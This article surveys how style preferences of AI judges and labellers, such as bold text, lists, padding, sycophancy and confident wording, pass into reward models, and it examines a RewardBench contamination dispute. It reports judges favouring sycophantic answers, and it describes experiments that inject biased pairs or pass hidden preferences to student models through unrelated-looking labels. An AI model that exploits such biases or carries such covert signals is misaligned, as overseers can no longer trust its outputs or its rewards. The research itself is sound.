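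Removing a feature can also damage an answer. A list without its numbers may read as a string of fragments, and a labeller could reasonably reject it for that. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both would contain the side effects of rewriting. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. The paper tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user), using 100 questions for each.

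### People and models on the same pairs

Three people also judged each of these pairs, and their preference rate is a better standard than 50%. If people prefer the structured version of an answer 80% of the time, a labeller should too, and one that picked it only half the time would be missing something readers value.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the human majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language-model judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Across the five features, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. People picked the longer version 33.7% of the time and the reward models 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The three judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also picked the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

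The 39.4% should be compared with how often people disagreed with one another. Leaving out ties and three-way splits, about 22% of individual votes went against the majority. For length, the figure was 28%, and all three people agreed on only about one pair in six. A good part of the conflict between models and people may therefore be ordinary disagreement about taste. The evidence against the models is clearer for vagueness, where the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions were technical, and agreed with one another much more often.

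The reward models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. This fits the earlier counts, in which both people and GPT-4 favoured lists.

The results on length seem to contradict the Arena votes, where longer answers did better. The likely reason is that longer Arena answers often contain more information, while the longer rewrites mostly added padding, because GPT-4o had instructions to change nothing but the length. People can like detail and dislike padding, and word count doesn't distinguish between them.

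GPT-4's preference for emojis is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues found no such preference among Arena voters, and Chen and colleagues later estimated a small negative coefficient for emojis, which also suggests that voters do not favour them. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people do not share GPT-4's preference for links, but the evidence for this is weaker. Links appeared in 1.2% of the Arena answers that people preferred and 1.1% of the others, too few to rule out a modest preference.

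### Judges in 2026

Later models have different preferences from GPT-4 Turbo and from one another. Recent studies mostly call these models judges, but a judge does the same task as a labeller.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of texts with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. He subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown, so a judge with no preference would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72, Claude Sonnet 4 68, Llama 3.3 70B 40 and GPT-4o 10.

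On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With 60 human votes, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the judge at 97% clearly favoured markdown more than the humans did, but the one at 73% may not have. These annotators preferred formatting much less often than the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which suggests that human taste depends heavily on the questions and on how the researchers edit the answers.

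The five judges also differed on length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no added content, the two Gemini models and Llama favoured the padded answer. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer. When the shorter answer was instead a cut-off version of the longer one, all five picked the complete answer 88–100% of the time, so they could recognise missing content.

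In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each test changed one thing about a pair. The researchers counted the verdicts that changed and subtracted the number that change when a judge receives the same prompt twice.

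Position bias had almost disappeared in the 2026 judges. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 of every 100 verdicts by any of them, compared with 37 by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 by GPT-4o. Soumik also found almost no position bias. The bias persists in some other kinds of judge. The October study found it in all eight of its "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

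Lukassen and colleagues report that all five 2026 judges were biased against verbose answers, the reverse of the familiar verbosity bias. After GPT-4 Turbo padded the better answer in each pair with redundant phrases, the 2026 judges chose that answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often. The researchers call the newer judges' behaviour a bias because the judging prompt said to ignore length. But the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also rejected padding about two-thirds of the time, so the newer judges may be closer to human readers on this point than GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

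Tone had a larger effect. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 points less often. Some rewrites were extreme, and one angry answer to a sum about car prices opened with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Rewriting can also make an answer less clear, and no people judged these pairs, so it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from the judges' preferences about tone.

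Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered its share of the 2026 judges' verdicts by 32 to 39 points, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo chose answers with citations slightly more often. Penalizing the citations may have been reasonable, since they were fake and some were implausible, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest.

Judges also vary in how they treat the citations in chatbots' ordinary answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions from the SciArena dataset. They compared researchers' votes with the verdicts of four open-weight models, using a regression that controlled for length and content. The researchers who voted preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. All four models favoured varied sources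 more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. An increase of one standard deviation in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic and 2.1 points with Llama, and had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, also showed almost no preference for longer answers.

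Hou and colleagues then ran pair tests on a smaller dataset, ResearchQA. They changed the reference list under one answer but not the answer itself. Shuffling the words in the titles or putting in wrong years made all four judges less likely to choose that answer. Wrong years in the past had a larger effect than years in the future, even though a source from the future is impossible. The judges' choices depended on how the references looked, but not reliably on whether they made sense.

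A developer who switches labellers may therefore get a different set of preferences. Results for GPT-4 Turbo are a poor guide to a 2026 model, and even two models from the same year can differ. Lukassen and colleagues did not test the newest judges' preferences for bold text and lists, so those need to be measured separately.

### When a style preference is an error

Suppose the user who asked why bread goes stale now asks how to revive a stale loaf. One answer is a numbered list: dampen the crust, heat the loaf for ten minutes, let it cool slightly, eat it the same day. The other has the same words in a paragraph. The list is better because a cook with wet hands can find the next step at a glance. For the original question, a list may be worse because it can separate a cause from its effect.

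A labeller that picks a list for a recipe and a paragraph for an explanation is judging well, but how often it picks the list in a pair test would depend on the mix of questions. The list's win rate would be 100% with only recipes, 0% with only explanations, and 50% with equal numbers of each. A rate near 50% may therefore mean that the labeller judges well or that it is indifferent to format, and a high rate may mean that it judges well or that it favours lists whatever the question. Reporting the win rate separately for each kind of question would help to distinguish these cases.

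Researchers disagree about what the standard should be. Soumik counts any preference between two versions with the same content as bias, so he treats a tie as the right verdict on every one of his markdown pairs. This suits a developer who wants to measure content alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead take the human rate as the target, which allows style to be part of quality. LMSYS takes a similar view of human votes, arguing that style matters as well as content and that leaderboards should show the two effects separately.

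The human standard lets us estimate how much of a judge's preference goes beyond what readers share. One judge in Soumik's study preferred markdown 73% of the time, against 57% for people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to reward gaps of about 0.99 and 0.28, so the judge's excess preference is about 0.71. For the judge at 97%, the excess is about 3.2. These figures are rough because the human sample is small and the strength of a preference is hard to infer from pairs with identical content.

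Human preferences are an inconsistent standard, though. In SciArena, the researchers who voted had no clear preference for longer answers. In ResearchQA, where the annotators were also experts, a standard increase in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points. People also misjudge quality, and a list can make an answer look more thorough than it is. Votes show only whether readers liked a format, but researchers could test whether it helps by timing how quickly readers find a step or checking what they remember.

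A style preference is most clearly an error when it outweighs something more important, such as accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Few people asking how to revive a stale loaf would accept a wrong oven temperature in exchange for better grammar. Whether a list is better than a paragraph is harder to settle in general, because it also depends on where the answer will appear. A numbered list that helps on a phone screen may be tiresome when a voice assistant reads it aloud, so the same preference label can be right for one product and wrong for another.

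## How the labeller's preferences enter the reward model

A reward model can pass a labeller's preference for bold text on to a chatbot only if it first learns that preference from the labels. The labels don't record the labeller's reasons, so if style influenced the labeller's choices, the scores that best predict the labels include a bonus for style. The Bradley–Terry model gives the size of that bonus.

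### From log-odds to rewards

Suppose the labeller's choice depends on the quality of two answers and on whether each contains bold text. Let *q*(*x*, *y*) be the quality of answer *y* to prompt *x* as the labeller assesses it. Let *s*(*y*) be 1 if the answer has bold text and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the weight the labeller gives to bold text. The labeller then picks B over A with probability

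$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(q(x,B) - q(x,A) + w\,[s(B) - s(A)]\big)$$

The expression inside σ is the log-odds of picking B: the logarithm of the probability of B divided by the probability of A. Call the probability *p*, and let *d* be the gap between the reward model's scores for B and A. Over many verdicts on this pair, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

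The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when *d* equals the labeller's log-odds. Applying this to every pair gives

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w\,s(y) + c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. The reward model has learned *w* along with quality. This isn't a failure of training, because a reward without the style term would predict the labels less well.

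Random errors, by contrast, bring rewards closer together without moving one answer ahead of another because of its style. If the labeller reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, an answer with a true lead of 1 wins 68% of comparisons instead of 73%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. Small datasets also add sampling error. The standard error of a 50% win rate is 5 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.5 points with 10,000, so a larger dataset mostly removes this kind of error. More labels don't reduce *w*, which pushes every verdict about bold text in the same direction, but only let the reward model estimate it more precisely.

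*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same distinction to human annotators whose judgement shifts under stress. Suppose stress makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer, and 20% of the labels come from stressed annotators. The average rate then rises by 3 points, however many labels there are. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. The paper is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but the argument applies more strongly when GPT-4 makes every label, because there are no other labels to dilute its preferences as the remaining 80% do in the human example.

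In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the Bradley–Terry model to derive the conditions under which bias in annotators' choices creates a reward gap between answers that endorse the user's beliefs and answers that do not. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments.

### The size of the bonus

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate of 89.5% for bold text at equal content gives a rough value for *w*:

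$$w = \ln\frac{0.895}{0.105} \approx 2.14$$

A reward model that fitted such labels would add 2.14 to the score of any answer with bold text. A plain answer would have to be better by that much to tie:

| Plain answer's lead in quality | Bold answer's lead in reward | Chance that the labeller picks the bold answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 | 89.5% |
| 1 | 1.14 | 76% |
| 2.14 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.86 | 30% |

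Suppose the labeller picks a correct answer over a wrong one 95% of the time when neither has bold text, which corresponds to a quality gap of 2.94. Adding bold text to the wrong answer would reduce the gap to 0.80, and the labeller would then pick the correct answer only 69% of the time.

The value of 2.14 is approximate because Zhang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, and the Bradley–Terry model has no ties. Leaving out the ties gives a *w* of about 4.4, since GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 80 times as often as the plain one. Both values also depend on the assumption that the labeller's choices follow the logistic curve, but a very consistent labeller can have an extreme win rate with only a slight preference.

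### When style stands in for quality

The derivation assumes that the reward model can distinguish quality from style. Bullet points are easy to detect, but checking an answer's accuracy may take knowledge that the reward model lacks.

In the earlier example, a strong model used bullet points more often than a weak one, and the labeller considered only correctness. When only one of the two answers has bullet points, that answer wins 71% of the time. A reward model that recognised quality perfectly would give bullet points no bonus, while one that detected only bullet points would give them a bonus of 0.92. A real reward model's bonus would probably be somewhere between the two, so the model could favour bullet points even though its labeller did not.

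Bharadwaj and colleagues found an imbalance of this kind in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, on which all four of their reward models had trained. When only one answer in a pair had a structured format, such as a list, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They then compared the reward models' choices with people's choices on rewritten answers. Across the five features they studied, the average correlation between a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

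The researchers conclude that reward models can turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. Part of that increase may come from how they counted. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so a small bonus for lists can make it pick the list nearly every time when two answers are otherwise equal, even though the labels it was trained on favoured lists only 65.5% of the time.

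The choice of models that write the answers can also link style to the labels, even without a labeller. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one writes every rejected answer. If the two models use a style feature at rates *p*<sub>c</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub>, the best guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

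$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

For rates of 60% and 20%, the formula gives 70%. It also applies within each type of prompt. One model might use more headings than the other in mathematics and fewer in coding, so that the differences cancel across the whole dataset. A reward model that can distinguish the two types of prompt could still exploit both differences.

In the actual data, style was strongly linked to which answer was chosen. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a comparison dataset with answers from many models and labels from a language model, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. Length barely distinguished the answers of one pair of OLMo 2 models, but a simple classifier that used only formatting could still tell their answers to mathematics problems apart. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen answer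 above a random rejected one, was 83% for this pair and 100% for another pair of models, compared with 50% for guessing.

Generating answers with many models, as UltraFeedback did, weakens these accidental links. Curci and colleagues prove that the link disappears if the selection depends only on desirable features and the style feature is unrelated to them. The first condition fails when the labeller prefers bold text. A varied pool of answers may then contain many pairs in which only one answer has bold text, and a reward model can learn *w* from those pairs.

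### Adding biased labels on purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested how many biased labels it takes to change a reward model. They started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 1 and deleted the pairs that contained the feature they were studying. They then added a small number of new pairs. In each, the chosen answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on each mixture and measured how often it picked the version with the feature in 200 test pairs:

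| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picked bold text | Picked lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, the researchers added at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough partly because the two answers in each pair had the same content, so only the feature could explain the label. The added labels were also all consistent, and the filtered data contained no counterexamples. The researchers made the test pairs by the same method as the added pairs, so the test closely resembled the training, and even a small bonus could decide which answer scored higher.

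Because the researchers chose the added labels themselves, the experiment shows how sensitive a reward model is to a consistent pattern. It does not show how much of GPT-4's preferences the model learns from ordinary labels.

They also used the same method to train a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4's scores rather than by the experimenters, without deleting any pairs for their formatting. This model picked the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. A model trained after they had deleted all pairs with bold text or lists picked those versions 49% and 52.5% of the time. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of the answers, so even a rare feature was enough to produce a preference for it.

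This is good evidence that the preference came from the labelled pairs and not from the starting model, which was the same in both cases. It is weaker evidence that the preference began with GPT-4. Answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, and the deletions removed 57% of the pairs, which could have changed the reward model for other reasons.

### Tastes of trained reward models

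If reward models simply copied GPT-4's preferences, those trained on its labels should give similar results to GPT-4 in pair tests. Zhang and colleagues' tests of existing models show that they often don't. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the version with each feature, with ties counted as half:

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Zephyr | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 37.5% | 95.5% | 98% |
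| Lists | 75.75% | 50% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.75% | 26.5% | 15% | 55% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 72% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Links | 87.25% | 58% | 64.5% | 27% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.75% | 21% | 59.5% | 28.5% |

Zephyr is a chatbot based on Mistral 7B and trained on UltraFeedback with DPO, so its probabilities relative to those of its base model serve as rewards. GPT-4 had labelled its training pairs, but Zephyr tended to score bold text lower and showed no preference about lists. FsfairX is a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 700,000 pairs from eight collections, including UltraFeedback. Some of its labels came from people, so it is a less direct test of whether reward models inherit an AI labeller's preferences. Like GPT-4, it favoured bold text, but it picked the version with emojis only 15% of the time. ArmoRM, which scores several attributes separately, showed no preference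 about lists but favoured bold text even more than GPT-4 Turbo did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to how often each feature appears in the training data, and this explanation fits some features. In FsfairX's data, 15.4% of preferred answers and 15.9% of the others had exclamation marks, and FsfairX favoured answers without them. In UltraFeedback, links were more common in preferred answers, and Zephyr tended to favour answers with links. But exclamation marks were slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred answers (22.5%) than in the others (24%), and Zephyr still chose answers with them 72% of the time.

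Zephyr also differs from Zhang and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on unfiltered UltraFeedback and strongly favoured both bold text and lists. The two had different base models, training methods and selections of pairs, and no experiment shows which difference mattered most. A labeller's taste therefore does not pass to a reward model automatically. Transfer depends on how often only one answer in a pair has a given feature, and on what else differs between the answers. The starting model and the training method may affect it too.

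Developers can even reverse a reward model's preference for length through their choice of data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 180 words, and then with a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to prevent a preference for length, picked the padded answer less often and sometimes preferred the short wrong one.

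All five reward models also favoured confident wording. They preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When a correct answer began with such a phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues do not trace this preference to particular labels, so it could come from the training data, the base model or both.

### Preferences from the base model

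Labels can set a reward only for the differences that appear in the training pairs. For other differences, the reward model's scores depend largely on what it learned before preference training. A reward model and a judge can therefore share a preference because they come from the same model family, even if none of the labels reflected it.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for inherited preferences in ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked short questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on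 the same preference data.

The researchers then used a standard list of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, ability, freedom) or communion (love, family, friendship). Across 27 questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of 0.40–0.43). On average, five of the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring words concerned communion and none concerned agency. For the Llama-based models, 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency.

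The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, even before instruction training. This suggests that the difference comes from pretraining, but the reward models also had different developers and training data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing.

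Training on more labels narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. In further models trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap largely disappeared at around 100,000 pairs, though a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both. Two existing reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, showed a large gap even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

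These results cover only one-word answers, and they concern values rather than formatting. The study did not measure judges' scores, and the models that the researchers trained themselves had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Still, the results show that two developers can train on the same labels and get reward models with different preferences. If a judge from the same family as the reward model gave the resulting model a high score, part of that score could come from their shared pretraining rather than the labels.

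### Sensitivity to a model family's writing

A reward model may also respond to the way a particular language model writes, including habits of phrasing that counting lists or emojis would not detect. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each model, adjusting for the answer's length, and then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's result. A high result means that a text is unusually typical of one model, rather than predictable under all of them.

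The researchers correlated these results with the scores from their five reward models. The average absolute correlation for each reward model was between 0.08 and 0.12, so similarity to a given language model's writing accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models, some correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, accounting for 4–16% of the variation. Every reward model therefore favoured the writing of some language models and penalised that of others.

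Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to recognise the models whose answers fill open preference datasets. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher. The correlations do not separate style from quality, because text typical of a strong Qwen model may also be more accurate than text typical of Llama 2, and a good reward model should then score it higher. A clearer test would have one model rewrite another's answers without changing their content.

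The study also leaves out the most common labellers, because the calculation requires the probability of every word and the researchers could not get these probabilities from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. They consider it plausible that reward models are sensitive to those models' styles too, but they did not test whether training on GPT-4's labels makes a reward model favour GPT-4's phrasing.

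### Signals hidden in labels and scores

In the examples so far, a reader could in principle find the preferred feature in the answers. Two 2026 studies tested whether a judge can pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. In both, the judge trained a chatbot, the "student", without a separate reward model.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a student model write sequences of numbers. A judge that had been told it loved cats, lions or pandas chose among the sequences, and its choices became preference labels. After training the student on these labels with DPO, the researchers asked it about its favourite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions and compared its answers with those of a control student whose judge had no such instruction.

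The student trained by the cat-loving judge gave "cat" a higher probability than the control did on 80% of the questions. For lions, the figure was 96%. Training students on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered the figures to 2% and 4%, so the direction of the labels mattered. The method failed for pandas, where the figure was only 44% with the original labels. A second round of DPO weakened the overall effect for all three animals.

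The study's main result shows that labels can carry a hidden preference, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary labeller passes one on. The student and the judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge didn't state its choices. They were inferred from how much the animal instruction changed the probability the judge gave to each sequence. In a more realistic version, the judge saw two sequences and had to name the one it preferred. When its bias came only from the instruction, the original labels produced less preference for the target animal than the reversed labels did, for all three animals.

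Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a similar effect when a judge scores the student's own outputs during reinforcement learning. The students, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, wrote invented words or numbers. In the main experiments, the judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal. Kim and Choi trained students in pairs whose judges preferred different animals, then measured whether the students' preferences moved apart in the expected direction.

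They ran 48 versions of the experiment and excluded two because too few of the students' outputs followed the rules. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46, using a threshold at which about 5% of such findings should be false. All 17 effects went in the judge's direction but were small, with the relative probability of the two animals' names differing between paired students by about 2% to 18%.

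To test the cause, Kim and Choi also ran two versions of the experiment in which they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. The transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before, so general effects of training are unlikely to have produced it.

Few of the changes appeared in the students' written answers. The choice of animal shifted in two of the 12 versions where the researchers sampled answers, and neither shift could be distinguished from chance after correcting for the number of tests. Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They found transfer at some point in training in seven of 12 versions. By the end it was present in six, four in the judge's direction and two against it. In three versions, all with Qwen, the choices implied by the students' probabilities moved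 in the judge's direction by up to one percentage point.

The relationship between judge and student made a large difference. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 versions when the judge came from the other model family, or in 16 tests with judges of 8 billion parameters, including judges from the student's own family. These judges scored the outputs differently according to their assigned animal, but they favoured different outputs than the student's own model did. Effects this small could have gone undetected, but the results suggest that hidden signals are a minor concern when GPT-4 labels data for an unrelated open model. They matter more to a developer that uses a model to score its own close copies, though nobody has yet shown the effect in reinforcement learning with students larger than 1.7 billion parameters.

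## Reading reward-model benchmarks that share a source with the training data

A reward model that has learned GPT-4's preferences should do especially well on a benchmark that treats GPT-4's verdicts as correct. In October 2024, researchers at Nvidia suggested that this was why a competing reward model beat theirs on part of RewardBench. Theirs is the best-known claim of this kind, but the way the benchmark's pairs were created suggests that much of the gap has other causes.

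### Nvidia's comparison with Skywork

Wang and colleagues trained their reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, on the human labels in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference. It scored 94.1 on RewardBench, just ahead of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model from the company Skywork AI, which scored 93.8. On Chat Hard, one of RewardBench's four sections, Nvidia's model trailed by 85.7 to 91.4. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, which are difficult because the two answers are close in quality or because the worse one looks better. Wang and colleagues compared the models on its six subsets and noted where they believed each subset's ground truth came from:

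| Subset | Ground truth, according to Nvidia | Pairs | Nvidia's model | Skywork's model | Skywork's lead in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | People | 46 | 76.1% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Neighbor | People | 134 | 88.8% | 89.6% | 1 |
| Natural | People | 100 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1 |
| GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 10 |
| GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 72.3% | 91.5% | 9 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 75.7% | 86.5% | 4 |

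The last column multiplies the percentages by the subset sizes that Lambert and colleagues give for RewardBench. Skywork's model led by 26 pairs, 23 of them in the three subsets that Nvidia attributed to GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues offered "one possible explanation" for the Skywork model's lead on Chat Hard, which is that it may have learned to predict GPT-4's judgements from OffsetBias, a dataset in its training data that they describe as judged by GPT-4. Nvidia is more confident on the description page for its own model, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, where it calls OffsetBias a likely cause and concludes that Skywork's model is better at predicting GPT-4's preferences but not people's. Nvidia had an interest in this conclusion, because it implies that the two models are equally good on Chat Hard once the bias is taken into account.

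### Where the Chat Hard labels came from

All the subsets except MT-Bench Hard come from LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs built to test judges (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*). In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other, which may look more polished, does not.

Suppose the instruction is to explain why bread goes stale. To make a GPTInst pair, GPT-4 writes a similar instruction with a different meaning, such as "explain why bread goes mouldy", and ChatGPT answers that one. Its answer may be fluent and accurate, but it is wrong for the original instruction. The correct answer comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. To make a GPTOut pair, GPT-4 writes a plausible but unhelpful or incorrect answer to the original instruction. For example, it might write that bread goes stale only because it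 dries out.

| Subset | Source of the wrong answer | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The researchers | They designed it not to follow the instruction |
| Neighbor | A strong model or a person, answering a similar question from the same dataset | It answers a different question |
| Natural | An existing preference dataset | Human preferences, which the researchers checked and corrected |
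| GPTInst | ChatGPT, answering a question that GPT-4 altered | It answers a different question |
| GPTOut | GPT-4 | GPT-4 had instructions to make it unhelpful or incorrect |
| MT-Bench Hard | One of several chatbots | GPT-4 gave it a lower grade |

Zeng and colleagues then used ChatGPT to judge the pairs in the four subsets other than Natural and MT-Bench Hard, and discarded those it mostly got right. They inspected the remaining pairs themselves, and corrected or removed any without an objectively better answer. Two authors who had not curated the pairs independently labelled a sample of 80 and agreed on 94%.

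GPT-4 therefore helped to write the GPTInst and GPTOut pairs, but it did not choose the winners. If it had, it would have scored close to 100% on both subsets, apart from some inconsistency when the answers changed places. With a plain prompt, it picked the correct answer only 76.6% of the time on each. The best prompt that Zeng and colleagues tried raised its scores to 89.7% on GPTInst and 79.8% on GPTOut.

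These scores also make it unlikely that Skywork's model succeeded by copying GPT-4. A perfect copy of GPT-4's plain-prompt verdicts would have scored about 77% on both subsets, well below Skywork's 97.8% and 91.5%. On GPTInst it would even have scored below Nvidia's model.

GPT-4's part in writing the pairs could still affect the scores. Zeng and colleagues, who created LLMBar, warn that judges based on GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on the GPTOut subset, because GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers. They left the question for later work. Wang and colleagues cite them as having noted that such tasks favour models trained on GPT-4 data, but the original warning covers only GPT-4 itself as the judge, on that one subset.

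### What OffsetBias could have taught the model

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, built their dataset to counter judges' preference for polished but wrong answers. Its 8,504 pairs make up about a tenth of the 81,973 pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, used to train Skywork's model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list GPT-4 as the annotator of OffsetBias, which may be why Nvidia described it as GPT-4's judgements. But the method of construction determined which answer was better, as in GPTInst and GPTOut. GPT-4 mainly wrote rejected answers, producing 7,460 of them (88%), and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest. GPT-4 also checked that altered instructions differed from the originals and that answers written to be wrong were wrong.

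A reward model that learned anything about GPT-4's style from these pairs would mostly have learned to score it lower. Park and colleagues suggest this may be partly why the dataset works, since other preference datasets contain many chosen answers by GPT-4. The effect would be the opposite of the stylistic transfer Nvidia had in mind, but it could still help on GPTOut, where GPT-4 wrote every wrong answer.

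A simpler explanation is that OffsetBias resembles the test. For 3,062 of its pairs, Park and colleagues adapted LLMBar's GPTInst method and had GPT-4 alter the instruction, then answer the altered version. The other 5,442 pairs resemble GPTOut, because a strong model had to write an answer that looked right but contained an error. Park and colleagues had also studied judges' mistakes on LLMBar and other benchmarks before designing the dataset. Both projects took some of their instructions from Alpaca. Skywork's model had therefore trained on thousands of pairs much like those in the two subsets.

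Park and colleagues trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on other preference data, first without OffsetBias and then with it. If OffsetBias explains Skywork's lead, the subsets on which it helped this judge most should be those on which Skywork's model was furthest ahead:

| Subset | Judge without OffsetBias | Judge with OffsetBias | Gain in points | Skywork's lead over Nvidia in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
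| GPTInst | 73.4% | 91.8% | 18.4 | 10.8 |
| Neighbor | 64.2% | 81.0% | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| Manual | 57.6% | 71.7% | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| Natural | 81.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| GPTOut | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.0 | 19.2 |

The two columns match for GPTInst but not for Neighbor or GPTOut. Skywork's lead is largest on GPTOut, where OffsetBias barely helped the judge, so that lead may come from something else in Skywork's data or base model. The comparison is imperfect because Park and colleagues' judge was smaller than Skywork's model and generated its verdicts as text.

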